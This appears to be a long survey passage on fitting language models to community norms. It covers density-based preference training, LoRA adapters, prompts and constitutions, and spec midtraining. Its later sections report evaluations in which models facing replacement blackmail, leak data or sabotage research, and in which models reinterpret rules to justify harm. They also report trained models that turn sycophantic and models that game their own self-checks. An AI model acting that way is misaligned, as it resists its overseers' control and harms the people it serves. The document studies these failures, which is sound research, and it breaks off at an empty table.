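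Suppose a single number describes each reply, from 0 for pure comfort to 10 for pure instruction. The support group has accepted three replies to similar posts, at 1, 2 and 3. The distances between them are 1, 1 and 2, so the median and σ are both 1. Candidate A is at 2.5 and candidate B is at 5.

| Accepted reply | Contribution to A | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|
| At 1 | 0.32 | 0.0003 |
| At 2 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
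| At 3 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Density (average) | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Candidate A therefore becomes the better answer, and the model learns to offer more comfort and fewer instructions, even though nobody voted on either answer or wrote a rule.

#### Whether density predicts votes

Gerard and Volkova first tested density on seven subreddits from the Stanford dataset, where the votes are known. Members preferred the higher-density reply least often in r/AskCulinary (57% of the time) and most often in r/AskHistorians (72%). (The paper's text gives the lower figure as 58%, but its table gives 57%.) A reward model trained on labelled preferences identified the preferred reply between 65% and 80% of the time. Averaged across the seven subreddits, density matched members' preferences about 64% of the time and the reward model about 72%. When the researchers ignored context and compared each candidate with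 a random set of 1,000 replies, density's average fell to about 57%, so much of the method's success depends on finding similar posts.

Density also did better when the vote was lopsided, which is encouraging because a community presumably cares most about cases where its members clearly agree.

The reward model in this comparison was trained on the members' own votes and a set of comparisons from Anthropic about which chatbot answers were more helpful, not on judgments from contractors hired to judge these communities. So the test shows that density recovers part of the information in members' votes, but not whether it would do better or worse than paid raters, which a group choosing between them would want to know.

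Another problem with the test is that the pool of replies used to estimate density included both the winning and losing replies from each pair. All of them had at least one upvote, but the test mostly measured whether typical replies get more votes. A pool of well-liked replies might have given better results, though a developer would need votes to build one.

In r/AskHR, the method needed only 50 pairs to reach 95% of its best accuracy, while in r/AskHistorians it needed 1,450. But a collection of 50 posts is too small to have 150 nearest neighbours, so the method was presumably comparing each candidate with everything available. That works in r/AskHR, where ignoring context lowered accuracy by only three percentage points, but it may not work in a small community where context matters more. Gerard and Volkova recommend human supervision for small communities.

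#### Whether it produces better replies

The main experiment used three collections of posts about eating disorders, from Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums. A fourth collection came from Russian-language groups on the social network VK that document an armed conflict. Gerard and Volkova trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and compared DGRO with the base model, the model given examples in its prompt, and supervised fine-tuning on the community's text. The table shows how often judges preferred the DGRO reply.

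| Community | Against the base model | Against prompting with examples | Against fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75.4% | 65.8% | 53.8% |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72.2% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76.1% | 66.3% | 56.9% |
| Conflict documentation, VK | 80.7% | 59.9% | 55.3% |

The Reddit figure in the last column is uncertain. Gerard and Volkova report 53.8% in their table but 58.8% in their text, where they call the result highly significant (p < 0.001). Given the table's margin of error of about 3 percentage points, only 58.8% would be that significant. The error may therefore be in the table, but nothing in the paper confirms this. The advantage over plain fine-tuning is modest with either figure.

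The larger margins in the other columns are less informative than they look, because Pythia is a small model from 2023, and models of that kind make poor use of examples in a prompt. A current model given the same examples would do much better, and might well beat all four versions of Pythia.

AI also did nearly all the judging. Three small commercial models each judged every comparison three times, on whether a reply was relevant and sounded like an authentic member. Experts checked 200 examples, and the AI judges agreed with the majority of experts 78% of the time. If the judges' mistakes were random, they would pull the win rates towards 50%, and DGRO's real advantage would be larger than reported. But if the judges all favoured a certain style, that alone could explain an advantage of four to eight points. The experts' check doesn't rule this out, because the experts compared models'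 replies with real members' replies, not DGRO's replies with those of fine-tuning.

One example in the paper suggests what the difference might be. When a user was about to binge, the fine-tuned model said it was sorry several times in slightly different words. The DGRO model acknowledged that such moments are hard, mentioned the person's progress and suggested that they pause and breathe. The DGRO model's reply is clearly better, but this is only one example, and the researchers picked it.

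### When a typical reply is a bad one

DGRO depends on the assumption that replies close to the usual ones are better. Gerard and Volkova describe a case where this assumption failed. In an eating disorder community, someone wrote that many people were getting semaglutide, a weight loss drug, from pharmacies that mix their own versions, and that this was not necessarily unsafe. A member who appeared to be a doctor replied that nobody could guarantee the safety of those versions. The system generated two candidate replies, a confused message from a supposed pharmacist, which at least mentioned the drug, and a definition of the keto diet. The keto definition scored higher on density, so the model would have learned to prefer an irrelevant remark about dieting in a community where such remarks can do harm.

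Suppose the candidates in the toy example are at 8 and 9, far from all three accepted replies. Both densities are almost zero, but the density at 8 is still about 245 times the density at 9. DPO uses only the order of the two answers, so this pair counts as much in training as the clear choice between 2.5 and 5. A developer could discard pairs in which both candidates have very low density. This seems likely to help, but Gerard and Volkova did not test it.

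A good reply can also have low density because it is rare. Suppose that 95 of every 100 replies in the support group offer sympathy, and five tell someone with dangerous symptoms to go to hospital. Searching for similar posts helps if the group has seen such symptoms before and responded well. If it hasn't, the sympathetic reply will score higher, even though this is when it is most dangerous.

Communities also sometimes reward replies for being unusual. Spangher and colleagues asked two annotators to look at texts that scored high under the full model but not under the written criteria. Many had a twist or a surprising ending, and others stood out for their novelty. These qualities would tend to lower a text's density score. The finding weakens the case for using density on a forum where members value wit or new ideas, though it comes from stories, jokes and articles, and originality probably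 matters less when someone is asking for support.

The assumption that a community endorses the posts it accepts is most plausible where moderators are strict. Moderators of r/AskHistorians expect detailed answers with sources and remove those that fall short, so most of what remains is good. Density came within two percentage points of the reward model there. On a forum where moderators rarely intervene, a post may have stayed up because nobody noticed it, so its presence doesn't show that the community endorsed it.

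Votes avoid some of these problems because members can use them to reward a rare reply they recognise as excellent. A community that has votes should probably train on them directly and use density only where votes are missing. The published results support this, since the model trained mainly on votes beat density in all seven subreddits.

### Using posts without asking

Paying members of a sensitive community to judge answers can harm them, because they have to read the bad ones. Learning from existing posts avoids this harm but takes away their chance to refuse. Chu and colleagues note that some of the tweets they collected disclosed diagnoses and body weights, and that many of the people who wrote them had assumed they were anonymous. Kumar and colleagues add that Reddit users often delete old comments, but there may be no way to make a model unlearn the comments it was trained on.

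Gerard and Volkova worked with clinicians and had approval from an ethics board. They recommend consulting the people affected before anyone deploys such a model in a mental health forum, and letting members opt out where possible. For the support group, this could mean announcing the plan, removing the posts of anyone who objects and training on the rest. But if the members who object are mainly those with the most painful histories, the model will learn the group's norms from everyone else.

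## Adapters and prompts as places to keep a community's norms

A developer that has collected a group's rules, principles or posts still has to decide where to put them. Retraining a whole model for every forum would be expensive, and if two forums share a model, a change made for an eating disorder support group would also affect a forum for doctors. Many proposals therefore leave the main model unchanged and keep each community's norms in a small, separate adapter or prompt.

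Goyal and colleagues suggest that platforms train a lightweight adapter for each community. Their VASTU benchmark tests whether models recognise the comments a community values. They found that qualities that earn approval in one kind of community often lose approval in another. A model can learn these differences from examples, even if members may be unable to describe them.

The other view is that a capable model needs only a good description of the community. A description requires no training, members can read it, and a moderator can change it in a minute. It may also work better with each new model, whereas a group usually has to retrain its adapter. How well a description works depends heavily on the model, so results from older experiments may not hold for newer models.

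### How a LoRA adapter works

A language model contains many large grids of numbers, called weight matrices. Each one multiplies a list of numbers representing the text and produces a new list. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in every matrix. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product acts as a correction:

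output = Wx + (α/r) × BAx

Here x is the input, r is the rank, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, then B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Their product is the same size as W, but the developer trains only 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the 16,777,216 in W.

Using fewer numbers limits the corrections an adapter can make. For example, a three-by-three correction matrix of rank 1 is the product of a column B and a row A. If B is (1, 0, 2) and A is (3, 1, 0), the rows of the product are (3, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (6, 2, 0). Every row is a multiple of A, so the six numbers in B and A cannot produce every possible three-by-three matrix. In a larger matrix with a rank of 16, each row can combine multiples of 16 different rows.

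Hu and colleagues guessed that fine-tuning mostly needs simple corrections like these, and their experiments support this. On standard language tests, a small model called RoBERTa averaged 87.2 when they trained 0.3 million numbers with LoRA, compared with 86.4 when they trained all 125 million. For GPT-3, a rank of one or two could be enough. But these experiments used tasks such as summarising conversations and turning questions into database queries, and a community's norms may need a higher rank.

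Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. The developer can use supervised fine-tuning, DPO or another method, and training changes only A and B. An adapter can therefore hold what a model learned from a code of conduct, from revised answers or from members' votes.

### What a small file allows

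A full copy of GPT-3 is 350 gigabytes. Hu and colleagues' adapter for it was 35 megabytes, so 100 adapted versions need about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 full copies. A server can switch from the doctors' adapter to the support group's by subtracting one correction from W and adding the other, and the adapted model answers as fast as the original. But a server that has merged one forum's correction into W cannot easily answer questions from both forums in the same batch. It can do so by keeping the corrections separate, which makes it somewhat slower.

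Training an adapter also takes little computing. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), a project on generating cultural norms, trained an adapter with 86.6 million parameters for a 9-billion-parameter model in 37 minutes on one graphics processor. For most groups, collecting good examples will probably cost far more than the computing.

A group can store its own adapter and decide who may use it. If a member wants their posts removed, the group can delete the adapter and train a new one without those posts. This partly answers the worry that a model cannot unlearn deleted comments, although the same posts may also be in the main model's pretraining data.

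Owning an adapter file gives a group only limited independence. The adapter adjusts one particular set of weights, so it does nothing without the main model. If a company owns that model and keeps the weights private, the group also needs the company to accept adapters.

An adapter may also represent its group poorly. *RedditPersona* compared five ways of dividing Reddit users into communities, with an adapter for each, using 16 million comments from 112 subreddits related to urban well-being. In all five cases, the more clearly the generated text pointed to a particular community, the less it resembled real text overall. Perhaps the more recognisable adapters exaggerated their communities' habits.

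### Joining community models to a larger one

A small adapted model may know a community's views but write worse answers than a large model. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes an early attempt to combine the two. The researchers used LoRA to train six copies of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, on left-wing, centrist and right-wing text from news outlets and social media. When a user asks a question, each community model writes a comment, and a larger model uses these comments in one of three ways:

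- For an Overton answer, it summarises all of them.
- For a steerable answer, it picks the comment that best fits the requested perspective and bases its answer on that.
- For a distributional answer, it calculates the probability of each option once with each comment, then averages the results using each community's share of the population.

Suppose the larger model gives an option 80% after reading one community's comment and 30% after reading another's. If the communities make up 60% and 40% of the population, the combined figure is 60%.

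The larger model can be a closed commercial one, because the method needs only its answers and their probabilities. On survey questions answered from the perspective of particular American groups, the method raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 53.1% to 56.4%. With Llama 2 13B, accuracy was 50.8%, compared with 45.6% for the best alternative. Adding a seventh model, trained on descriptions of Asian or African culture, brought the system's answers 5 to 7% closer to those of survey respondents in the relevant countries, with little effect elsewhere. A neglected community could therefore be represented without retraining the main model.

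However, the larger model writes the final answer. On average, this answer reflected only about half of the comments, and about a third of its sentences had no basis in any of them. If the support group's module wrote a reply without numbers, the larger model might still add a calorie range.

Later tests were less favourable. In *VISPA*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested Modular Pluralism on the original datasets with Llama 2 13B. It covered 22% of the relevant values, compared with 30% for a method that prompts one model to adopt several personas. On health questions, Modular Pluralism covered fewer values than the unmodified main model in six of seven cases. Zheng and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which adjusts a model's internal activations, but the result is plausible. Community models trained on political news probably have little to contribute to a medical dilemma,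 and their comments may distract the main model.

### Moderation adapters on unfamiliar forums

Adapters have worked better in moderation. In *MoMoE*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained one adapter for each of seven subreddits, including r/AskHistorians, r/politics and r/science. Each adapter learned from past comments labelled by whether moderators had removed them. For each new comment, the system estimates which of the seven communities it most resembles and combines the decisions of the most relevant adapters. GPT-4o then writes an explanation of the result for the human moderators.

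On the seven original subreddits, adapted models scored much higher than GPT-4o prompted without examples. In r/AskHistorians, for example, the best adapter had an F1 score of 0.77 and GPT-4o had 0.38. The researchers then tested the system on 30 subreddits that had contributed no training data. The best combination of adapters scored 0.72, while a single model trained on all seven communities scored 0.66. GPT-4o and its smaller version scored between 0.52 and 0.57.

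A new forum with no moderation history could therefore borrow from established ones, but the benefit would depend on the forum. One version built on Llama scored as high as 0.78 in r/Overwatch, while another scored only 0.45 in r/hillaryclinton. The researchers also trained adapters on types of violation, such as incivility and spam, instead of on communities. With Llama, these adapters were more consistent, scoring between 0.58 and 0.69 in every community, but their best score was lower.

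Borrowing probably works because many removals involve problems that most forums recognise. It is less likely to help with a norm that few other forums share. For example, the training data for the seven adapters probably included little to show that a calorie count can harm a reader.

### Recognising the comments members value

VASTU tests whether a model can recognise comments that a subreddit's members like. The model has to distinguish comments with scores in the top 5% of their subreddit from comments in the bottom 70%. The dataset contains 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, half from each group.

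The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen valued comment than to a randomly chosen ordinary one, so a model with an AUROC of 0.74 ranks about three in four such pairs correctly. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Method | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, one trained per community | 0.74 | 0.72 |
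| ModernBERT, one trained on all communities | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Small language models with adapters, comment only | 0.64–0.65 | 0.42–0.43 |
| The same, with the community and preceding comment | 0.70–0.71 | 0.48–0.49 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with a list of human values | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with the community and preceding comment | 0.62 | 0.44 |

ModernBERT, an encoder (a small model that can classify text but not write replies), clearly did best. With a plain prompt, large models missed over 80% of the comments that members valued. Goyal and colleagues found that GPT-4o often wrongly rejected short jokes, swearing and references that only members would understand. It also accepted some comments that sounded authoritative but fell short of r/AskHistorians' standards. Asking models to reason first, or to consider a list of human values, reduced the share of valued comments they missed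 by nearly 30 percentage points.

The adapted language models' advantage over GPT-4o is less certain than the AUROC column suggests. The prompted models answered only yes or no, so their AUROC is the average of how often they accept valued comments and how often they reject ordinary ones. A model that can give graded scores will usually get a higher AUROC. The adapted models' figures seem to come from graded scores, because yes-or-no answers could hardly produce both an AUROC of 0.65 and an F1 of 0.42 on a balanced dataset. By F1, the best adapted model and the best-prompted GPT-4o are almost level, at 0.49 and 0.48.

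VASTU also offers little support for giving each community its own module. Training ModernBERT separately for each community raised its AUROC by only 0.01, and Goyal and colleagues left community-specific adapters for future work. The moderation results are somewhat more encouraging, since several specialised adapters together outperformed one model trained on the pooled data. Still, training on community data at all seems to matter more than keeping each community's data separate.

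The comments in VASTU are from 2016 and 2017, and the newest model the researchers prompted was GPT-5 mini. A model that recognises a good comment may not be able to write one, though a developer could use it to choose among several drafts.

### How much a description tells a model

CommunityBench tests descriptions on a much larger scale, with 12,149 questions from 6,919 Reddit communities. Lin and Wei had a language model summarise each community's values from its 50 most upvoted posts, and the style of each discussion from its top 20 comments. Even with these profiles, the best model, DeepSeek-V3, picked the preferred reply only 40% of the time. Accuracy rose slightly with model size, from 35% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 37% for the 72-billion-parameter version.

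GPT-4o picked the preferred reply 39% of the time, but it correctly identified which community had produced a set of replies and votes 84% of the time. It identified the community nearly as well without the votes, so it was probably relying on topic and vocabulary. A model can therefore recognize a community without being able to predict what its members like. Topic would be a weaker clue if the communities discussed the same subject from different sides. *STEER-BENCH* (2025) provides 30 contrasting pairs of subreddits for such tests, with 5,500 multiple-choice questions.

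Models did worst when Lin and Wei gave them only basic information about a subreddit, better with a written profile and best with raw conversations. A group that relies on a prompt should probably include real exchanges as well as a statement of its values. The exchanges may matter most for small communities, where accuracy was lower, perhaps because the models had seen fewer of their posts in pretraining. No method can avoid every error, since votes partly depend on when a reply appeared.

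### Results with newer models

Newer models can do much better when a norm is clear and the prompt tells them to look for it. For *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) wrote 38 group chats in which the participants follow an unstated norm. In one, friends respond to bad news with a practical next step instead of sympathy. The model reads the chat and writes the next message, and an AI judge decides whether that message follows the norm.

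Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 37% of the chats with an ordinary prompt and in 84% when the prompt mentioned that the group might have a repeated pattern or norm. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rose from 47% to 82% with the same hint, but GPT-5.5 hardly improved and Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse. Even with the hint, the average across eight models was only 46%.

The test is small and artificial, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the answers and may have favoured its own. Winiarek and colleagues chose norms that a reader could infer from a few messages. A rule against mentioning numbers is similarly easy to infer, so a current model could probably learn it from a handful of the support group's threads. The many small preferences behind members' votes are harder to demonstrate in a short chat.

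Moderation is still difficult for at least one fairly recent model. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a Reddit comment broke a community rule and, if so, which one. GPT-5.2 was right 55% of the time from the comment alone and 58% with the most helpful context, compared with 50% for always answering that no rule had been broken.

A community can also keep its norms in a third place, a searchable file of past decisions. Before judging a comment, the system retrieves similar cases and adds them to the prompt. In the same benchmark, this improved one system, Jev, by 5 to 22 percentage points in three evaluations, but helped another, Laya, much less. For a forum with moderation records, such a file has some of the advantages of both adapters and prompts. It contains real examples, as an adapter's training data does, and moderators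 can delete or correct a case without retraining.

### Letting people compare the answers

Most of these tests measure whether a model can identify what people like. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, instead asked people to judge conversations with models built for them. They brought back 530 participants from the PRISM study, two years after those participants had rated answers from 21 models. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which:

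- an ordinary Llama 3.1 model
- a Llama 3.1 model with information about the participant in its prompt
- a model trained with DPO on all the PRISM participants' ratings
- a model trained on the same ratings that also learned a small set of numbers for each participant

Participants preferred both trained models to the prompted one, even though the prompted model processed 38 times as many tokens when answering. However, the numbers learned for each participant added very little benefit beyond training on everyone's ratings together. In VASTU, too, training helped but separate models added almost nothing.

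Communities differ from individuals, and members of a group with unusual norms might gain more from a separate module. Llama 3.1 is also old, so a current model might make better use of the prompt. People's preferences in a short test may be a poor guide to what helps them. Kirk and colleagues found that the trained models were wordier, more sycophantic and more likely to try to build a relationship with the user. A support group might well reject such a model even if newcomers enjoyed talking to it.

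*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) also found that an adapter worked better than a prompt, but the two were given different information. GPT-3.5 fine-tuned with LoRA reproduced the political preferences of a group of participants better than GPT-3.5 with a document in its prompt. The fine-tuned model was trained on the preferences of a sample of participants, while the document only summarised the proposals of their favourite candidate, Bolsonaro or Lula. Part of the adapter's advantage probably came from this better information.

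### Checking each answer against a constitution

A prompt can also give the model principles to check its answers against. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a constitution in the prompt and have the model write a draft. The model scores the draft from 1 to 5 on every principle. If all the scores are 3 or higher, the user receives the draft. Otherwise, the model writes a critique and a revised answer. This resembles the loop that used French criminal law, except that the model checks every principle and revises only when it finds a problem.

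Bell and colleagues chose some unusual principles, such as including a historical parallel from outside the West, so that the models could not rely on earlier training. GPT-4.1 judged the final answers. It agreed with human participants 81 to 89% of the time on whether an answer violated a principle, about as often as the participants agreed with each other.

With a constitution of 12 principles, the average violation rate fell from 7.7% in drafts to 3.5% after checking and revision for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 47% to 13% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The models wrote the drafts with the constitution already in the prompt, so the improvement came from checking and revising. These extra steps used about five times as many tokens. With a more conventional constitution about honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, they used under four times as many, probably because fewer drafts needed revision.

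This is attractive to small groups because it needs no training data. Its main weakness is that the same model writes and checks the draft. If the model doesn't treat praising a user's willpower as a mistake, it will give the draft a good score and leave the praise in.

A group could begin with a prompt, correct the constitution while it is easy to change, and train an adapter once the wording has settled. Bell and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 1,664 of the revised answers, then tested it without the constitution in the prompt. Its average score rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5, close to the 4.65 from the full checking process.

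Two findings call for caution. DPO on pairs of drafts and revisions raised the score only to 1.70, so the choice of training method mattered a great deal. When the researchers put the fine-tuned models through the checking process, the results could also be worse than with an ordinary model. They suspect that the models had learned to mention principles by name without really following them, which let bad drafts pass the check. If so, the AI judge might also have scored the fine-tuned model too high. These findings don't show whether trained norms are harder to override than a prompt.

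### Three groups that wrote their own constitutions

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which helped run the experiment with 1,002 Americans, built a tool that lets any group write a constitution for a model. CIP's *Community Models* describes how members propose principles and vote on them in Polis, and how the tool keeps those with high support in every opinion group. For each question, the model analyses the request against the constitution, then drafts, evaluates and refines its answer. The group does not need to train anything, but a model that follows its principles may still not be useful to its members.

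Among the groups that tried it, Sri Lankan journalists wanted a model that could explain technology policy in Sinhala, Tamil and English, using local examples. Nigerian influencers wanted warnings about privacy, misinformation and cultural offence. The Second Life Project, a community of people returning from long prison sentences, wanted a safe place to ask questions. Therapists employed by parole departments can pass conversations on to parole agents, so standard advice to talk to a therapist can put these people at risk. The project's constitution required the model always to put legal counsel ahead of contact with a parole officer. CIP thinks a panel of outside experts would probably have missed this.

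All three groups finished their constitutions and published models, but members often made little use of them afterwards. CIP believes this is because people mostly use chatbots alone, for their own tasks, and can get what they want by prompting an ordinary one. It also found that people tend to agree on abstract values, such as fairness, before they have identified what current models get wrong.

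CIP reports no measurements of whether the models followed their constitutions, so the low use is not evidence that they failed to. Nor does it favour adapters, because a chatbot with a community adapter would also have to compete with ChatGPT. Community models are easy to make, but it is harder to give people a reason to return to them. CIP's *Community Model Library* lists 22, including ones based on quotes from the film directors Werner Herzog and David Lynch.

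CIP concluded that community constitutions are most useful where a system makes decisions for many people and no individual can change how it works. Its examples are a school district's AI tutors, a hospital's triage system and a court's case management tools. A student or patient cannot fix a bad rule by writing a better prompt, so the people affected need a say in the rules. This argument is reasonable, but the three pilots did not test it because they involved personal chatbots. An institution's users may also have no alternative to its system, so heavy use would not prove that the constitution was good.

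A bot that replies in the support group's public threads would be closer to CIP's institutional examples than to a personal chatbot, because every newcomer would see its answers and none could change its instructions. CIP recommends starting with specific cases that existing models get wrong, then showing members the old and new answers side by side. The support group could start with the answer that praised someone's willpower.

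## Whether trained norms carry over to new situations

Suppose the eating disorder support group rewrites the answer that praised someone's willpower, along with 500 other bad answers, and fine-tunes a model on the new versions. None of the new answers contains a number. The model might learn what the group meant, that calorie and weight figures can harm people in recovery, or it might learn to avoid all numbers. The new answers fit both rules equally well, and the difference would only show when, say, a member in crisis asked for a helpline's phone number.

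Researchers call this problem underspecification. Training lowers a model's loss on the examples, and two rules that predict the same answers have the same loss. Which rule the model learns therefore depends on what it was already inclined to do. Bayes' rule gives a simplified picture:

odds of rule A over rule B after training = odds before training × (probability of the examples under A / probability of the examples under B)

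If both rules fit equally well, the last ratio is 1, and another 5,000 answers of the same kind would leave the odds unchanged. Language models don't literally apply Bayes' rule, but the formula suggests two remedies. A developer can add examples that fit one rule but not the other, such as a reply that gives the helpline's number, or can change the odds before fine-tuning starts. Adding examples only works for ambiguities somebody has noticed, so several research teams have tried to change the odds.

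### Midtraining on a model spec

A model spec, like a constitution, is a document that describes how a model should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a pretrained model on varied synthetic documents that discuss its spec and the reasons behind it. They then fine-tune the model on conversations in which an assistant follows the spec. The documents should teach the model what the spec requires and why, and the conversations should teach it to act accordingly.

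They first tried this with preferences about cheese. The fine-tuning data consisted of chats in which an assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Someone could have these preferences because they like affordable things, American things, or just the taste of those cheeses. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They midtrained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one on each spec, and fine-tuned both on the same chats.

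The two copies ended up with different values. One consistently preferred cheaper items in areas the cheese chats did not cover, such as art, transport and fashion. The other endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Midtraining alone had a weaker effect, so the chats strengthened it even though they were consistent with both values.

The same ambiguity could arise with community norms. The doctors' forum and the support group might both approve of a reply that refuses to give a calorie target to someone who is badly underweight, the doctors because the target is unsafe at that weight and the support group because it objects to any target. If the cheese result applies here, two models trained on this reply, each with documents explaining a different group's reason, could respond differently when a healthy person asks for a target.

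#### Tests with an email agent

Li and colleagues then tested whether the method prevents serious misbehaviour. In these tests, the model manages a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning data contained only single questions and answers, which are very different from running an inbox. The spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

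| Harmful actions | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Deliberative alignment baseline | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining and fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither midtraining nor fine-tuning came close to these results alone.

The baseline is modeled on OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), a method for teaching a reasoning model the text of its safety rules. OpenAI puts the relevant rules in a prompt and has a model reason about them in writing before it answers. It then deletes the rules from the prompt and fine-tunes on the reasoning and the answer, so the model learns to recall the rules unaided. Finally, OpenAI applies reinforcement learning, using a reward model that has access to the rules.

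Li and colleagues copied only the supervised stage of deliberative alignment. Their result therefore doesn't show that midtraining is better than the full method.

They also varied the amount of fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples while keeping midtraining at 41 million tokens. Midtrained models did better at every size and needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data for similar performance. But Qwen3 models fine-tuned on examples with written reasoning, without midtraining, nearly caught up at the largest sizes, where both versions took almost no harmful actions. Perhaps midtraining adds little once a model has enough worked examples, or perhaps the test had become too easy to show a difference. A group that generates its examples with a language model, as IBM did, could reach 80,000, but midtraining might help more when a group relies on its members' own writing, since they probably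 couldn't write that many.

#### Bare rules, reasons and subrules

Some developers prefer to give a model explicit rules, while others explain values and rely on the model's judgement. Li and colleagues compared three specs built around the same five rules. One stated only the rules, one added the reasons for each rule, and one split each rule into many subrules. The second and third specs were equally long, and the amount of training data was the same for all three.

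Adding either reasons or subrules to the rules reduced harmful behaviour. Reasons had a clearer advantage over subrules in reducing what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own rules to justify doing harm. For Qwen2.5, policy misuse appeared in 20% of cases with rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

A support group might have a rule against making members feel judged. A model trained only on the rule could give someone a calorie target because refusing might seem judgemental. If the training also explains that the rule exists so that members feel able to admit a relapse, it is much harder to justify giving the target that way.

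### Examples that include the reasoning

Including reasons in fine-tuning data also seems to matter. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from taking harmful actions in similar tests. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions 22% of the time, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

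The team first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar situations, in which the assistant always resisted the temptation. The rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction in the prompt, for example telling the assistant to think carefully about its role and act openly, and removed the instruction before training. In these transcripts the assistant still resisted, but it discussed its ethical reasons more often. Training on the best of these datasets reduced the rate to about 3%.

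The team trained a model on a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of close imitations of the test. The resulting model also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pass one kind of test.

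Most of the benefit depended on one step in making this dataset, in which Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution in its prompt. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, compared with about 1% for the full procedure. A community could copy the step cheaply by having a model rewrite draft answers with the relevant rule and the reason for it in its prompt.

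Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. They think a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AIs.

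In their test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Some of its good behaviour was apparently tied to the name, so a support group that renames a model should perhaps repeat its tests under the new name.

### Knowing a norm without applying it

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried similar methods on Gemini 3 Flash in 2026. The team wrote a list of desirable traits and generated documents, such as Reddit threads and emails, in which Gemini displayed those traits. They also generated chats in which the assistant displayed the traits without naming them.

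They tested the trained models in four situations unlike those chats. In one, the model acted as a therapist while another model, playing a client with delusions, tried to get it to agree with the delusions. In another, an AI auditor spent five turns trying to provoke the model into violating a trait. In the other two, the model used tools while under pressure to break rules. Fine-tuning on the chats helped in all four. Midtraining helped in most of them and often added to the effect of fine-tuning.

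Early midtrained models could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Asking a model to state a group's norms is therefore a poor test of whether it will follow them. The team also spent weeks getting no benefit from midtraining, which often damaged the model's general abilities. A volunteer-run forum would struggle to sustain weeks of unsuccessful training.

Models can also apply a norm too widely. In an early attempt, the researchers trained a model on examples in which the assistant sensibly asked for clarification. The dataset contained too few cases in which asking was unnecessary, so the model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The most effective version of the traits document explained how to weigh traits against each other and when not to follow them, though the team did not test the effect of this guidance separately.

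The support group's 500 answers have the same flaw, because they all avoid numbers. Adding replies that contain helpline numbers, appointment times and dates would show the model which numbers the norm allows.

Style can also carry over. When Google DeepMind removed examples that opened by validating the user's emotions, the share of the model's answers that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%. A support group's data would probably contain many such openings. Members may like them occasionally but find them insincere when every reply begins the same way.

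### A negative result from OpenAI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Adding synthetic documents about AIs making good choices reduced how often the models picked the harmful option in multiple-choice questions from 45% to 9%. On questions with no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Much of the advantage remained after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), which builds on this work, reports much less encouraging results.

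OpenAI midtrained a model the size of its o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of these documents. It trained a second copy on documents about AIs making bad choices and gave a third copy no midtraining. It then trained all three with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, but gave them no safety training.

On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were small. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. So the documents had some effect in conversations, but it hardly mattered whether the AIs in them behaved well or badly. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make the subject more salient to the model. When the models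 acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

The designs differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

| Study | Content of the documents | Later training | Effect in unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|---|
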